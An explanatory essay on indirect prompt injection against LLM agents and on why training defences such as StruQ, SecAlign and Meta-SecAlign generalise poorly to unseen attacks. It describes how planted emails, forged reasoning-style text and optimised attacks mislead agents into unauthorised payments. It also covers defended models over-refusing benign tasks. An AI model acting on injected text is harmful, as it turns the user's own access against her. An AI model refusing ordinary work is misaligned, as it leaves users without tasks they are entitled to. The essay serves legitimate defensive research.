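# Why training LLM agents against known prompt injections often fails on unseen attacks, and what robust retraining costs

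## What a prompt injection does to an agent's beliefs

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out a person's task by letting a language model call tools, which can search an inbox, open a web page, book a flight or move money. The model reads the result of each call before it picks the next one, and strangers write much of what it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that the agent will retrieve, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the agent from its user's task. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness to how language models work directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

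Developers can screen the text before the model reads it, restrict what the agent may do afterwards, or retrain the model on known malicious inputs until it stops acting on them. A retrained model often resists attacks that resemble its training examples but fails against attacks that use a strategy missing from them. Retraining can also make the model less useful, and it takes computing time. Why retraining falls short depends on what an injection changes during a run.

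### One inbox, step by step

In a hypothetical example, Dana runs a small design studio, and her AI assistant can read her inbox, send email and pay invoices from the company account. She asks it to summarise the day's emails. One is from a stranger and falsely claims that Dana has approved a £400 payment.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may then fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing. Next the model generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. In this case, the call is a request to read today's messages. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result, known in the literature as an observation,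 joins the model's context, the running text that the model reads on the next pass. On the second pass, the context of Dana's assistant therefore contains the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the stranger's email. The assistant should write a summary and stop, but if the injection works, it calls the payment tool.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the context at step $t$ as

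$$H_t = (s, t_u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, and $a$ and $o$ the earlier actions and observations. The model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on all of $H_t$. An action consists of some text and a set of tool calls, and the run ends when that set is empty. The attacker can alter some of the observations and nothing else: not the system prompt, not Dana's request, not the model's weights. But the model takes $H_t$ as a single input, so a change to one observation can shift every action that follows.

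Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool observations as untrusted, and background databases and training data as somewhere in between. Separators in the context mark where each input starts and ends, but the model still processes one continuous sequence. *SPA* (2026) points out that tool names and descriptions are also in the context, so a malicious description can bias the agent before it has run any tool.

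### From belief to payment

The stranger's email has to succeed at several steps before any money moves. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe these steps with a Belief-Intention-Permission framework in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them. "Belief" here means what the agent treats as true about the world, or about who has asked it to do what, when it chooses its next action. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

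In belief formation, the agent reads the email and comes to treat its claim as true. Shi and colleagues write this as $B_i(\varphi \mid \lambda)$, meaning that agent $i$ holds the proposition $\varphi$ with a label $\lambda$ that records where $\varphi$ came from, how intact and how old it is, and by what path it arrived. For Dana's assistant, $\varphi$ is "Dana has approved this payment" and $\lambda$ should be "email from an unverified sender". In intent generation, the agent forms a plan that names an action, its values, its target and the beliefs that justify it. Here the plan is to pay £400 to the stranger's account because Dana approved it. At the permission grant, the software around the model checks whether the agent may make payments. Dana gave it that power for her real invoices, so the payment goes through.

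A defence can interrupt this chain at any step. Shi and colleagues rely mostly on the permission check, where they propose blocking any high-risk action if the plan just before it cites a low-trust belief. A belief earns high trust only when the evidence for it passes a threshold and its source is verified or attested. Under this rule, the £400 would stay where it was even if the assistant were entirely wrong about Dana's approval. The rule assumes that the surrounding software can tell which beliefs a plan rests on. Shi and colleagues make this a requirement for the system, and they concede that their safety result depends on strong assumptions.

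Retraining intervenes at the start of the chain, to keep malicious input from becoming a belief the agent acts on. Shi and colleagues call this "hardening the belief update" and say that it struggles to generalise to unseen attacks and that robust retraining is expensive. They give no measurements for either claim, and both need checking. "Belief-hardening defence" is therefore a descriptive label, not an established term. Wang and colleagues write of model-level defences, He and colleagues of training-based ones, and "fine-tuning defence" is also common. All these names refer to training that changes a model's weights so that malicious input no longer shapes what it treats as true or authoritative.

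### Who is asking, and what is true

An attacker can try to make the assistant believe that a text is authoritative or that it is true. If the stranger's email passes for a message from Dana telling the assistant to pay, the assistant is mistaken about who is asking. If the email instead reads like an ordinary supplier's note and mentions in passing that Dana approved the invoice last week, the assistant can be right that a supplier wrote it and still be wrong about the approval.

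There is good evidence on how models come to be wrong about who is asking. Developers mark the source of each stretch of context with a role tag, such as "user" or "tool". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of those tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their internal signature. The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. The probe measured a "user" signal of between 76% and 88% in all four models, when it should have been almost zero if the tags determined how the models represented the text's role.

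Attacks succeed more often when the model misreads injected text in this way. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command, to send out a secret file, inside 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent whose task was to summarise a web page. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% of those where it registered most. Framings that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set, but all of the 5% that registered most strongly as user text. The email to Dana's assistant may therefore not need to be elaborate, because a bare claim to speak for Dana can change the model's internal reading of who is speaking.

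An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In another agent test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on all models but one, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged text in the style of the model's private reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. In a separate comparison, keeping the forged argument but removing the style reduced success from 61% to 10%, which is the best sign that the style itself makes the attack effective. The probe results are more correlational and cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far they hold for the largest current systems.

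There is less evidence on planted facts, and it comes from a less closely related setting. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers models that generate compliance documents from technical material. The models resisted several kinds of injection fairly well, including attempts to override their instructions. But attacks that supplied false information succeeded close to 100% of the time on most models, and nearly half the time on the most robust, a Claude Sonnet model. The paper suggests this is because being told that information is wrong and needs changing looks like normal use. These attacks therefore combined a false statement with a request to act on it, and writing a document is simpler than managing an inbox, so I would not apply the percentages to agents. The explanation does apply to them, because a false invoice date doesn't look like an attack either.

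The two sorts of mistake tend to show up in different parts of a tool call. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injection can change which tool the model selects, the values it supplies, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls. *SPA* similarly separates control flow (which tools run, and in what order) from data flow (which values reach them). When the assistant mistakes the stranger for Dana, it calls a payment tool although she asked only for a summary, and a monitor could notice the unexpected call. If Dana had instead asked it to pay every invoice she has approved, a payment would be expected, and only the payee would be wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues give a similar example in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains text that makes the model always choose it.

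A model that always knew who was speaking could therefore still be misled by false facts. Training can teach it that a supplier's email carries no authority to order payments, but not whether Dana approved this invoice, because that answer is in neither the email nor the weights. The assistant has to look it up in a record the supplier cannot edit. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* likewise recommends several sources of truth that a system can check against each other.

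### The user is not the attacker

People often discuss prompt injection together with jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safety rules. Dana would be jailbreaking the assistant if she herself tried to coax it into forging an invoice. The two overlap in direct prompt injection, where the person typing into the system tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong, and the agent still needs to complete her task.

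He and colleagues conclude that an agent facing an indirect injection has to ignore the attacker's task and still finish the user's. Refusal is often the right answer to a jailbreak, because the request itself is the problem, but refusing in response to an indirect injection would leave the user's task undone.

The injected task may also be ordinary. Dana's assistant is meant to pay invoices, so a request to pay one contains little that a model trained to recognise harmful requests would detect. Unlike a routine £400 payment, an injected request can sometimes be recognised by its content. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a security code.

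### Scoring an agent

Three numbers measure how well an agent meets these demands. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it still completes the user's task. Benign utility is the share of tasks it completes when there is no attack. Suppose Dana tries her assistant on five tasks, once with a clean inbox and once with the stranger's email in it. The results below are invented.

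| Dana's task | Clean inbox: task done | Attacked inbox: task done | Attacked inbox: stranger paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's emails | yes | yes | yes |
| Find the time of a meeting | yes | yes | no |
| Draft a reply to a client | yes | no | yes |
| List unpaid invoices | no | no | no |
| Forward an itinerary | yes | yes | no |

Benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. Utility under attack is 3/5, or 60%, and ASR is 2/5, or 40%. In the top row, the assistant writes the summary but also pays the stranger. Under the definition used by He and colleagues, that run would count towards utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues would exclude it because their definition also requires that the attack has no side effects, which would lower the figure to 2/5. Published figures for "utility under attack" can therefore differ even when the agents are the same.

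An assistant that refuses every request never pays the stranger, so its ASR is 0%, the best possible score. But its benign utility and its utility under attack are also 0%, so it is useless to Dana. A subtler failure is an assistant that works normally on a clean inbox but halts whenever it meets a suspicious email. It would keep its 80% benign utility and its 0% ASR, but anyone could stop Dana's work by sending her such an email. Incompetence also lowers ASR. In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, presumably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had led them to attempt it.

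ASR also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the agent's responses. A static attack uses text fixed in advance, without querying the defended agent. An adaptive attacker repeatedly revises the text based on how the agent responds. He et al. compared the two on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. The average ASR was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

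Repeating an attack can raise the chance that it succeeds at least once, even if the attacker never revises it. ASR@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once on about 65% of tasks.

Many of these measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It has 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, banking, travel and messaging settings, with placeholders where an attacker could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The original version pairs each user task with every attacker task in the same setting, which makes 629 attacked cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so results from different years may not cover the same cases. After each run, fixed code checks the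 simulated environment to see whether, for example, money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo is less informative about agents that must act on what they read. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt fully specifies, which makes defences that ignore the surrounding text look better than they are. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. For example, if Dana asks her assistant to do whatever the printer's email says is needed before Friday, an assistant that has learned to ignore every instruction in an email will leave the job undone.

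## How agents are trained to disregard known attacks

To train models against prompt injection, researchers usually take ordinary tasks, plant a second instruction in the text the model has to work on, and train the model to answer as if that instruction weren't there. Methods differ mainly in how they mark untrusted text and whether they also penalise answers that follow the planted instruction.

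### StruQ: separate channels for prompt and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, February 2024) is the oldest of the main methods. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. StruQ likewise gives a language model one channel for the developer's prompt and another for the data.

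Ordinary code builds the model's input. It separates the channels with reserved tokens (tokens are the units of text a model reads) and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. This much resembles the database fix, but the model still reads both channels as one sequence, and nothing forces it to treat the data channel only as data. It has to learn that through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

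Chen and colleagues started from a standard dataset in which each example has a prompt $p$, some data $d$ and a good response $r$. They left half of the examples alone to keep the model useful. In a quarter of them, they took another example at random and added its prompt and data to the end of the original data:

$$(p_j,\; d_j \,\|\, p_i \,\|\, d_i,\; r_j)$$

Here $j$ is the original example, $i$ is the added one, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. The target response is still $r_j$, the answer to the original prompt. In the remaining quarter, the inserted text opens with a fake response to the original prompt, set between invented markers, so that the first task seems finished and a new one seems to begin. Researchers call this a completion attack. Making these examples only requires joining existing texts, not searching for strong attacks, so it takes very little compute.

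The tests used two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and 208 tasks in which the injection was usually an instruction to print a fixed word. Completion attacks with the real markers succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models and never against the defended ones. The filter can't be the only cause, because the success rate of attacks with near-copies of the markers, which it lets through, also fell from 96% to 1%. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models.

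Automated attacks succeeded much more often. In one, a second language model writes and refines the injection. It succeeded 9% of the time on the defended Llama and 36% on the defended Mistral. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the injection work. It succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The training data included no examples from either attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the injections relate to the original task. Their training injections were unrelated to it, while 68% of those written by the second model were closely connected to it.

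### The instruction hierarchy: levels of privilege

A few months after StruQ, researchers at OpenAI extended the idea from two channels to several. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the text that tools return. The model should still follow an instruction from a lower level if it is consistent with those above it. For example, a chatbot that a developer sets up to sell cars should reply in Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not follow the customer's instruction to sell a car for a dollar.

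Training therefore needs examples of instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. Wallace and colleagues created the first kind by splitting up a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and placing the pieces at different levels. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. They also trained it to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen them.

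Their examples of indirect injection came from records of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions into the search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the target. They then trained the target to give its original answer despite those instructions. In this part of the data, they treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. If the same rule applied to email, the agent would not do Dana's printing job.

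Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. They take this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy.

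The result for other tools is only limited evidence of that, because the tool was new but the attacks were similar. The test injections came from a red-teaming model like the one that wrote the training attacks, and they again arrived in the lowest-ranked kind of message. The fine-tuned model also did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful adversarial attacks to keep working.

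The approach has since become common. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels, with a training penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. StruQ predates the 2024 hierarchy, although that paper describes the hierarchy as the first training-based response to prompt injection.

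### SecAlign: a preferred answer and a rejected one

Training works by adjusting a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. StruQ's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where $x$ is an input that contains an injection and $y_w$ is the answer to the legitimate task. The loss falls as that answer becomes more probable.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that training a model to give the good answer is not enough, because the attacker's answer can remain about as likely as before. An image classifier chooses from a handful of labels, so making the right label more likely almost automatically makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model can produce countless answers, and the probability that the good answer gains may come from any of them. SecAlign therefore shows the model both the good answer and the attacker's, and trains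 it to prefer the good one. It keeps StruQ's special markers and filter, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) points out.

In the original tests, SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% and that of optimised attacks mostly to below 10%. But when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the same recipe to two later Llama models, the optimised attack GCG succeeded 28.8% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model and 53.8% on the 70-billion-parameter model. They also found that SecAlign made agents much less useful, and designed Meta-SecAlign to avoid that.

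### How Meta-SecAlign builds a training example

Suppose the trusted instruction asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data is the single word "Omelette". Chen and colleagues turn this into a training example in four steps.

1. They draw a second example at random from the same dataset. In this case, it asks about the origins of yoga.
2. They insert the second instruction into the data. It goes at the end in 45% of examples and at the start in another 45%. The other 10% are completion attacks, in which a fake recipe comes first and the yoga question follows. The result is the attacked input, $x$.
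3. They give the original task, without the injection, to the model as it was before any defensive training. Its omelette recipe becomes the preferred answer, $y_w$.
4. They give the same undefended model the yoga question by itself. Its reply becomes the rejected answer, $y_l$.

The undefended model can safely write both answers because it never sees the two tasks together. Training on its own answers also avoids pushing it towards another model's style. SecAlign had used answers from an older model and always put the injection at the end of the data.

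The full training set has 19,157 of these examples. They come from a general collection of instructions and answers, so they contain no agent tasks, and the injected requests are harmless. The model has to apply what it learns from examples about topics such as omelettes and yoga to agent tasks that involve inboxes and payments.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

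$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to input $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the undefended model.
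- $\Delta(y)$ compares the two on a logarithmic scale. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. It is 0.1 here. With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further from its starting point to bring the loss down.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

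At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training makes the omelette recipe twice as likely and the yoga answer a hundred times less likely, the input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.69 + 4.61) = 0.53$, and the loss falls to about 0.46.

If the recipe had instead become half as likely, the loss would still have fallen, to about 0.52. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers, so the good answer can become less likely as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor.

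### Results on known attacks

The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* gives ASRs for static attacks before and after training:

| Model | SEP, before | SEP, after | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.3% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% | 6.4% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 4.0% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

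SEP is a benchmark of about 9,100 general tasks, each with its own injected instruction. If the model follows that instruction, its answer should contain a telltale word. Chen and colleagues tried six attacks on every task and counted a success if any worked, so these figures are a kind of ASR@6, which is a fairly strict measure.

Three of the six attacks are of types used in training: a plain instruction at the start of the data, a plain instruction at the end, and a completion attack, though with different fake markers. The other three add a sentence, absent from the training templates, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Qwen3-4B's fall from 97.3% to 5.8% therefore shows resistance to new tasks and partly new wording, but the attacks closely resemble the training examples.

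AgentDojo differs more from the training data because its tasks involve tool calls over several turns. Chen and colleagues used the ready-made attack with the highest success rate on the benchmark's leaderboard. This attack presents the attacker's task as an important message to deal with first. Its successes against Qwen3.6-27B fell from about 253 of 949 cases to about 21 after training. The attack's low starting success rate against Qwen3-4B is probably due partly to the model's limited ability, since it completed under half of the tasks even without an attack.

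The AgentDojo runs also included a second defence, a reminder of the user's request placed after the retrieved text. The reminder was present both before and after training, so it can't explain the fall in attack success rate (ASR), but it might have kept the final figures low. For Llama 3.3 70B, at least, it made little difference after training. Without the reminder, training reduced that model's ASR from 23.0% to 2.3%.

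Another test placed injections in the middle of the text, whereas the training injections were all at the start or end. Chen and colleagues had a language model scatter two to ten paraphrases of one instruction through the middle of each of about 11,000 news articles. The attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 52.9% to 0.0%. All of these attacks are static, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still get through. They point to newer work on that problem, including an adversarial training method called SecPO.

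### Safe answers without changed beliefs

All of these recipes train on the text that a model produces. The two losses above depend only on the probabilities of answers, with no term for how the model represents the source of a passage or whether it takes a claim to be true. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss, and different internal changes can produce the same answers. A model might learn to treat everything in the data channel as lacking authority, as the designers want, or it might learn a cruder habit that happens to give the right answers in training.

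Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B with the injection always at the end of the data, and it learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. Its ASR on AgentDojo was 0%, which alone would have suggested that it could distinguish the user's instructions from injected ones. But it completed only 15.5% of the clean tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. In one run, the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and it returned an empty reply because the user's instruction was the last one.

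Varying the injection's position during training produced a model that seems to have learned a better rule than skipping anything that resembles an instruction. Chen and colleagues put 804 sentences that tell someone to do something into the data channel and asked for each to be rewritten more concisely, a test that a model would fail if it skipped them. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B rewrote only 19.8% correctly, while the Meta-SecAlign version rewrote 78.9% correctly.

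This test still measures outputs, though. A more direct test would run a probe, like the one Ye and colleagues used for role confusion, on the same model before and after training. If training had changed how the model represents who is speaking, the probe should show injected commands as less like user text afterwards.

A model that has learned to respect the labels can still be wrong about a text's source, because a label only records where the surrounding software put the text. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training on role-structured data teaches models to give more weight to any text with a privileged tag, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent's software labels every input correctly and that untrusted text can't escape its field. If Dana's software mistakenly copied the stranger's email into her message, a well-trained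 assistant would give any instructions in the email the same authority as hers.

False facts planted in the data are a separate problem from injected instructions. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer the answer its undefended version writes when it takes the clean data at face value, so training never rewards the model for doubting the data.

### Training models to keep their facts

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closer to literally hardening beliefs. The study tested whether models would abandon correct answers when someone argued against them, and then trained the models not to.

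One study used 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments for the wrong answer, which appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. A fourth approach only repeated the false claim. Some versions added another tactic, such as a claim to authority, invented statistics, or a prompt telling the model that it had low self-esteem.

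Each conversation had up to four rounds of persuasion. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate yes/no prompt and read the model's answer from the probability of its first token. They kept this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later rounds. The check can detect when a model rejects an argument in conversation but changes its answer anyway. It still measures a stated answer, as the paper's title indicates.

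For training, Huang and colleagues collected cases in which each model had given in, and used 400 per model for fine-tuning and 100 for testing. The target response gives the correct answer, names the persuasive tactic, explains that rhetoric doesn't change the facts, and repeats the answer. They also tried simply telling the models, in the system prompt, to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The table shows how often initially correct answers survived all four rounds:

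| Model | No defence | Instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the model family. It more than doubled the score of Mistral 7B but did almost nothing for either Llama model, even though each had trained on its own failures. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved a lot, while the smaller one hardly improved. The figures for the larger Qwen are less certain, because another table in the paper gives 71.3% after fine-tuning instead of 63.1%, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned version without the added tactics. GPT-4o-mini did best, but the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's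 service and trained the open models with a lighter method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The instruction in the prompt produced most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, and sometimes more. Fine-tuning beat the instruction by under 4 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, but the instruction was better by more than 25 points for Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that Llama could hold on to its answers to some extent, and that 400 examples did not teach it to do so without the instruction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' results may differ because of earlier alignment training, architecture, or how well the lighter method works with so little data, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. They tested no frontier-scale models.

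The test used new questions but the same persuasion tactics as training, so even the 98.6% doesn't measure resistance to unfamiliar tactics. Every argument in training and testing also supported a false answer, so a model could score well by learning to reject any argument without judging whether it was right. In Dana's inbox, an assistant with that habit would resist the false claim that she had approved an invoice, but it would also dismiss a supplier's honest correction of a wrong account number.

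## The view that training teaches surface cues

A model that has learned to reject every argument has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. In 2026, two research teams, one led from the University of Southern California and the other from the University of Waterloo, argued that training against prompt injection mostly teaches shortcuts. Known attacks tend to share a commanding tone, a position in the text or a few telltale words, and a model can learn to resist them by those features alone. An attacker who keeps the request but changes the features then gets through.

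### Why a cue is enough

Training lowers the average loss over a fixed collection of $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the target answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between them. The loss depends only on the answers, so two rules that give the same answers on all $N$ examples have the same loss, even if one is sound and the other works only because of a coincidence in how someone built the data.

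Suppose Dana's developer trains her assistant on 1,000 invented emails, half of which contain an injection. Of the 500 injections, 495 contain a direct order to the assistant. Of the 500 clean emails, only 5 contain an order, and Dana wants all 5 orders followed. The assistant could learn the authority rule, which is to act on an instruction only if Dana gave it or asked the assistant to follow it. Or it could learn the tone rule, which is to ignore any sentence in an email that gives an order.

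| Emails | Number | Authority rule correct | Tone rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emails with an injection | 500 | 500 | 495 |
| Training emails without one | 500 | 500 | 495 |
| The same injections, reworded as statements | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| New emails with an order Dana wants followed | 200 | 200 | 0 |

In training, the tone rule is right 99% of the time, so switching to the authority rule would correct only 10 answers in 1,000. The attacker then rewrites the 500 injections to ask for the same payments, but only 25 still contain an order. If the assistant acts on every injection it doesn't ignore, its ASR rises from 1% to 95%. It also ignores all 200 orders that Dana wanted it to follow.

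Adding another 10,000 emails in the same proportions would leave the tone rule at 99%. To separate the two rules, the developer needs emails on which they disagree, such as injections that contain no orders and honest emails that do. Low training error reliably predicts low error on new examples only if they come from the same source as the training examples, and an attacker can choose examples from elsewhere.

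Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition for this failure using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. They expect a model to rely on a surface feature $\phi(x)$ when

$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

where $z$ is the label, "attack" or "benign". Taken literally, this can't happen in correctly labelled data. The intent then settles the label completely, and no other feature can reveal more. In the invented inbox, tone carries about 0.92 bits about the label, and knowing who authorised what carries the full 1 bit. The argument works with a weaker condition, though: the cue has to be almost as informative as the intent, and much easier for the model to pick up.

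StruQ and SecAlign train on answers, so they don't use those two labels either. But each training example with an injection still contains two instructions, and training rewards the model for answering one of them, so the model can lower its loss by using any cue that reliably distinguishes the two.

### Harmless questions in a suspicious place

Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained with StruQ or SecAlign. They used only harmless text, so every refusal was a mistake, and they tried to vary a single feature in each test.

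To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A model that ignores position should drop the second question about as often as the first. The table shows how often each model gave no usable answer:

| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
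|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6.0% | 74.0% |

The trained models usually answered the first question and often skipped the second. The StruQ version of Llama got 60% of the first MMLU questions right and 5% of the second ones. This is expected from the training data, because both training methods put the injected task at the end and reward answering only the earlier task.

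The Llama rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the Llama prompt puts the second question in the channel that these defences reserve for untrusted data. The system message tells the model to answer both questions, so a model that had learned which instructions have authority would do so. But the training included many tasks in that channel that the model was supposed to ignore, and the Llama models may have been reacting to the channel rather than to the order of the questions. The Mistral prompt rules out that explanation by keeping both questions in the same block of instructions. Its second-question failure rates on MMLU, 62.2% and 89.6%, are the best evidence in the study.

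The undefended rows are also an imperfect comparison, because those models saw each question by itself. Li and colleagues largely addressed this with a further test on Mistral. They built 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each and gave them to the undefended model and the StruQ version. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

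Empty or badly formatted replies counted as refusals, so the table doesn't show that the models treated the second question as suspicious. They may instead have learned to give one answer per prompt. Either way, Dana would be missing half of what she asked for.

### Trigger words and topics

Li and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, such as "override". They asked each model whether the prompt was an injection and counted a "yes" as a false refusal. Llama flagged 8 of the 113 prompts without a defense, 14 with StruQ training and 18 with SecAlign training. Mistral flagged 3 without a defense, 17 with StruQ and none with SecAlign. Training raised the false refusal rate by 5 to 12 percentage points in three cases and lowered it by 3 in the fourth.

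These effects are much smaller than the paper's headline figure, a rise in false refusals of up to 50%. That figure comes from external filters, separate programs that screen text before the model reads it. LakeraGuard, for instance, flagged 9.1% of an ordinary set of harmless prompts and 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words. The trigger words explain only part of the difference. When the researchers deleted them from the same prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%. Deletion had a larger effect on another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

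The test also measures a skill the models were not trained on. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow the right instruction when there are two, and a model could do that well but still fail to identify an injection when asked. A test closer to this training would put the trigger words into a document that the model has to summarise and check whether the summary gets worse.

The third bias concerns topics. Li and colleagues reason that because the defences train on a narrow range of subjects, the models should do worse on academic questions even without an attack. Llama's average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. No model solved any of the 30 competition maths problems in the third benchmark, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

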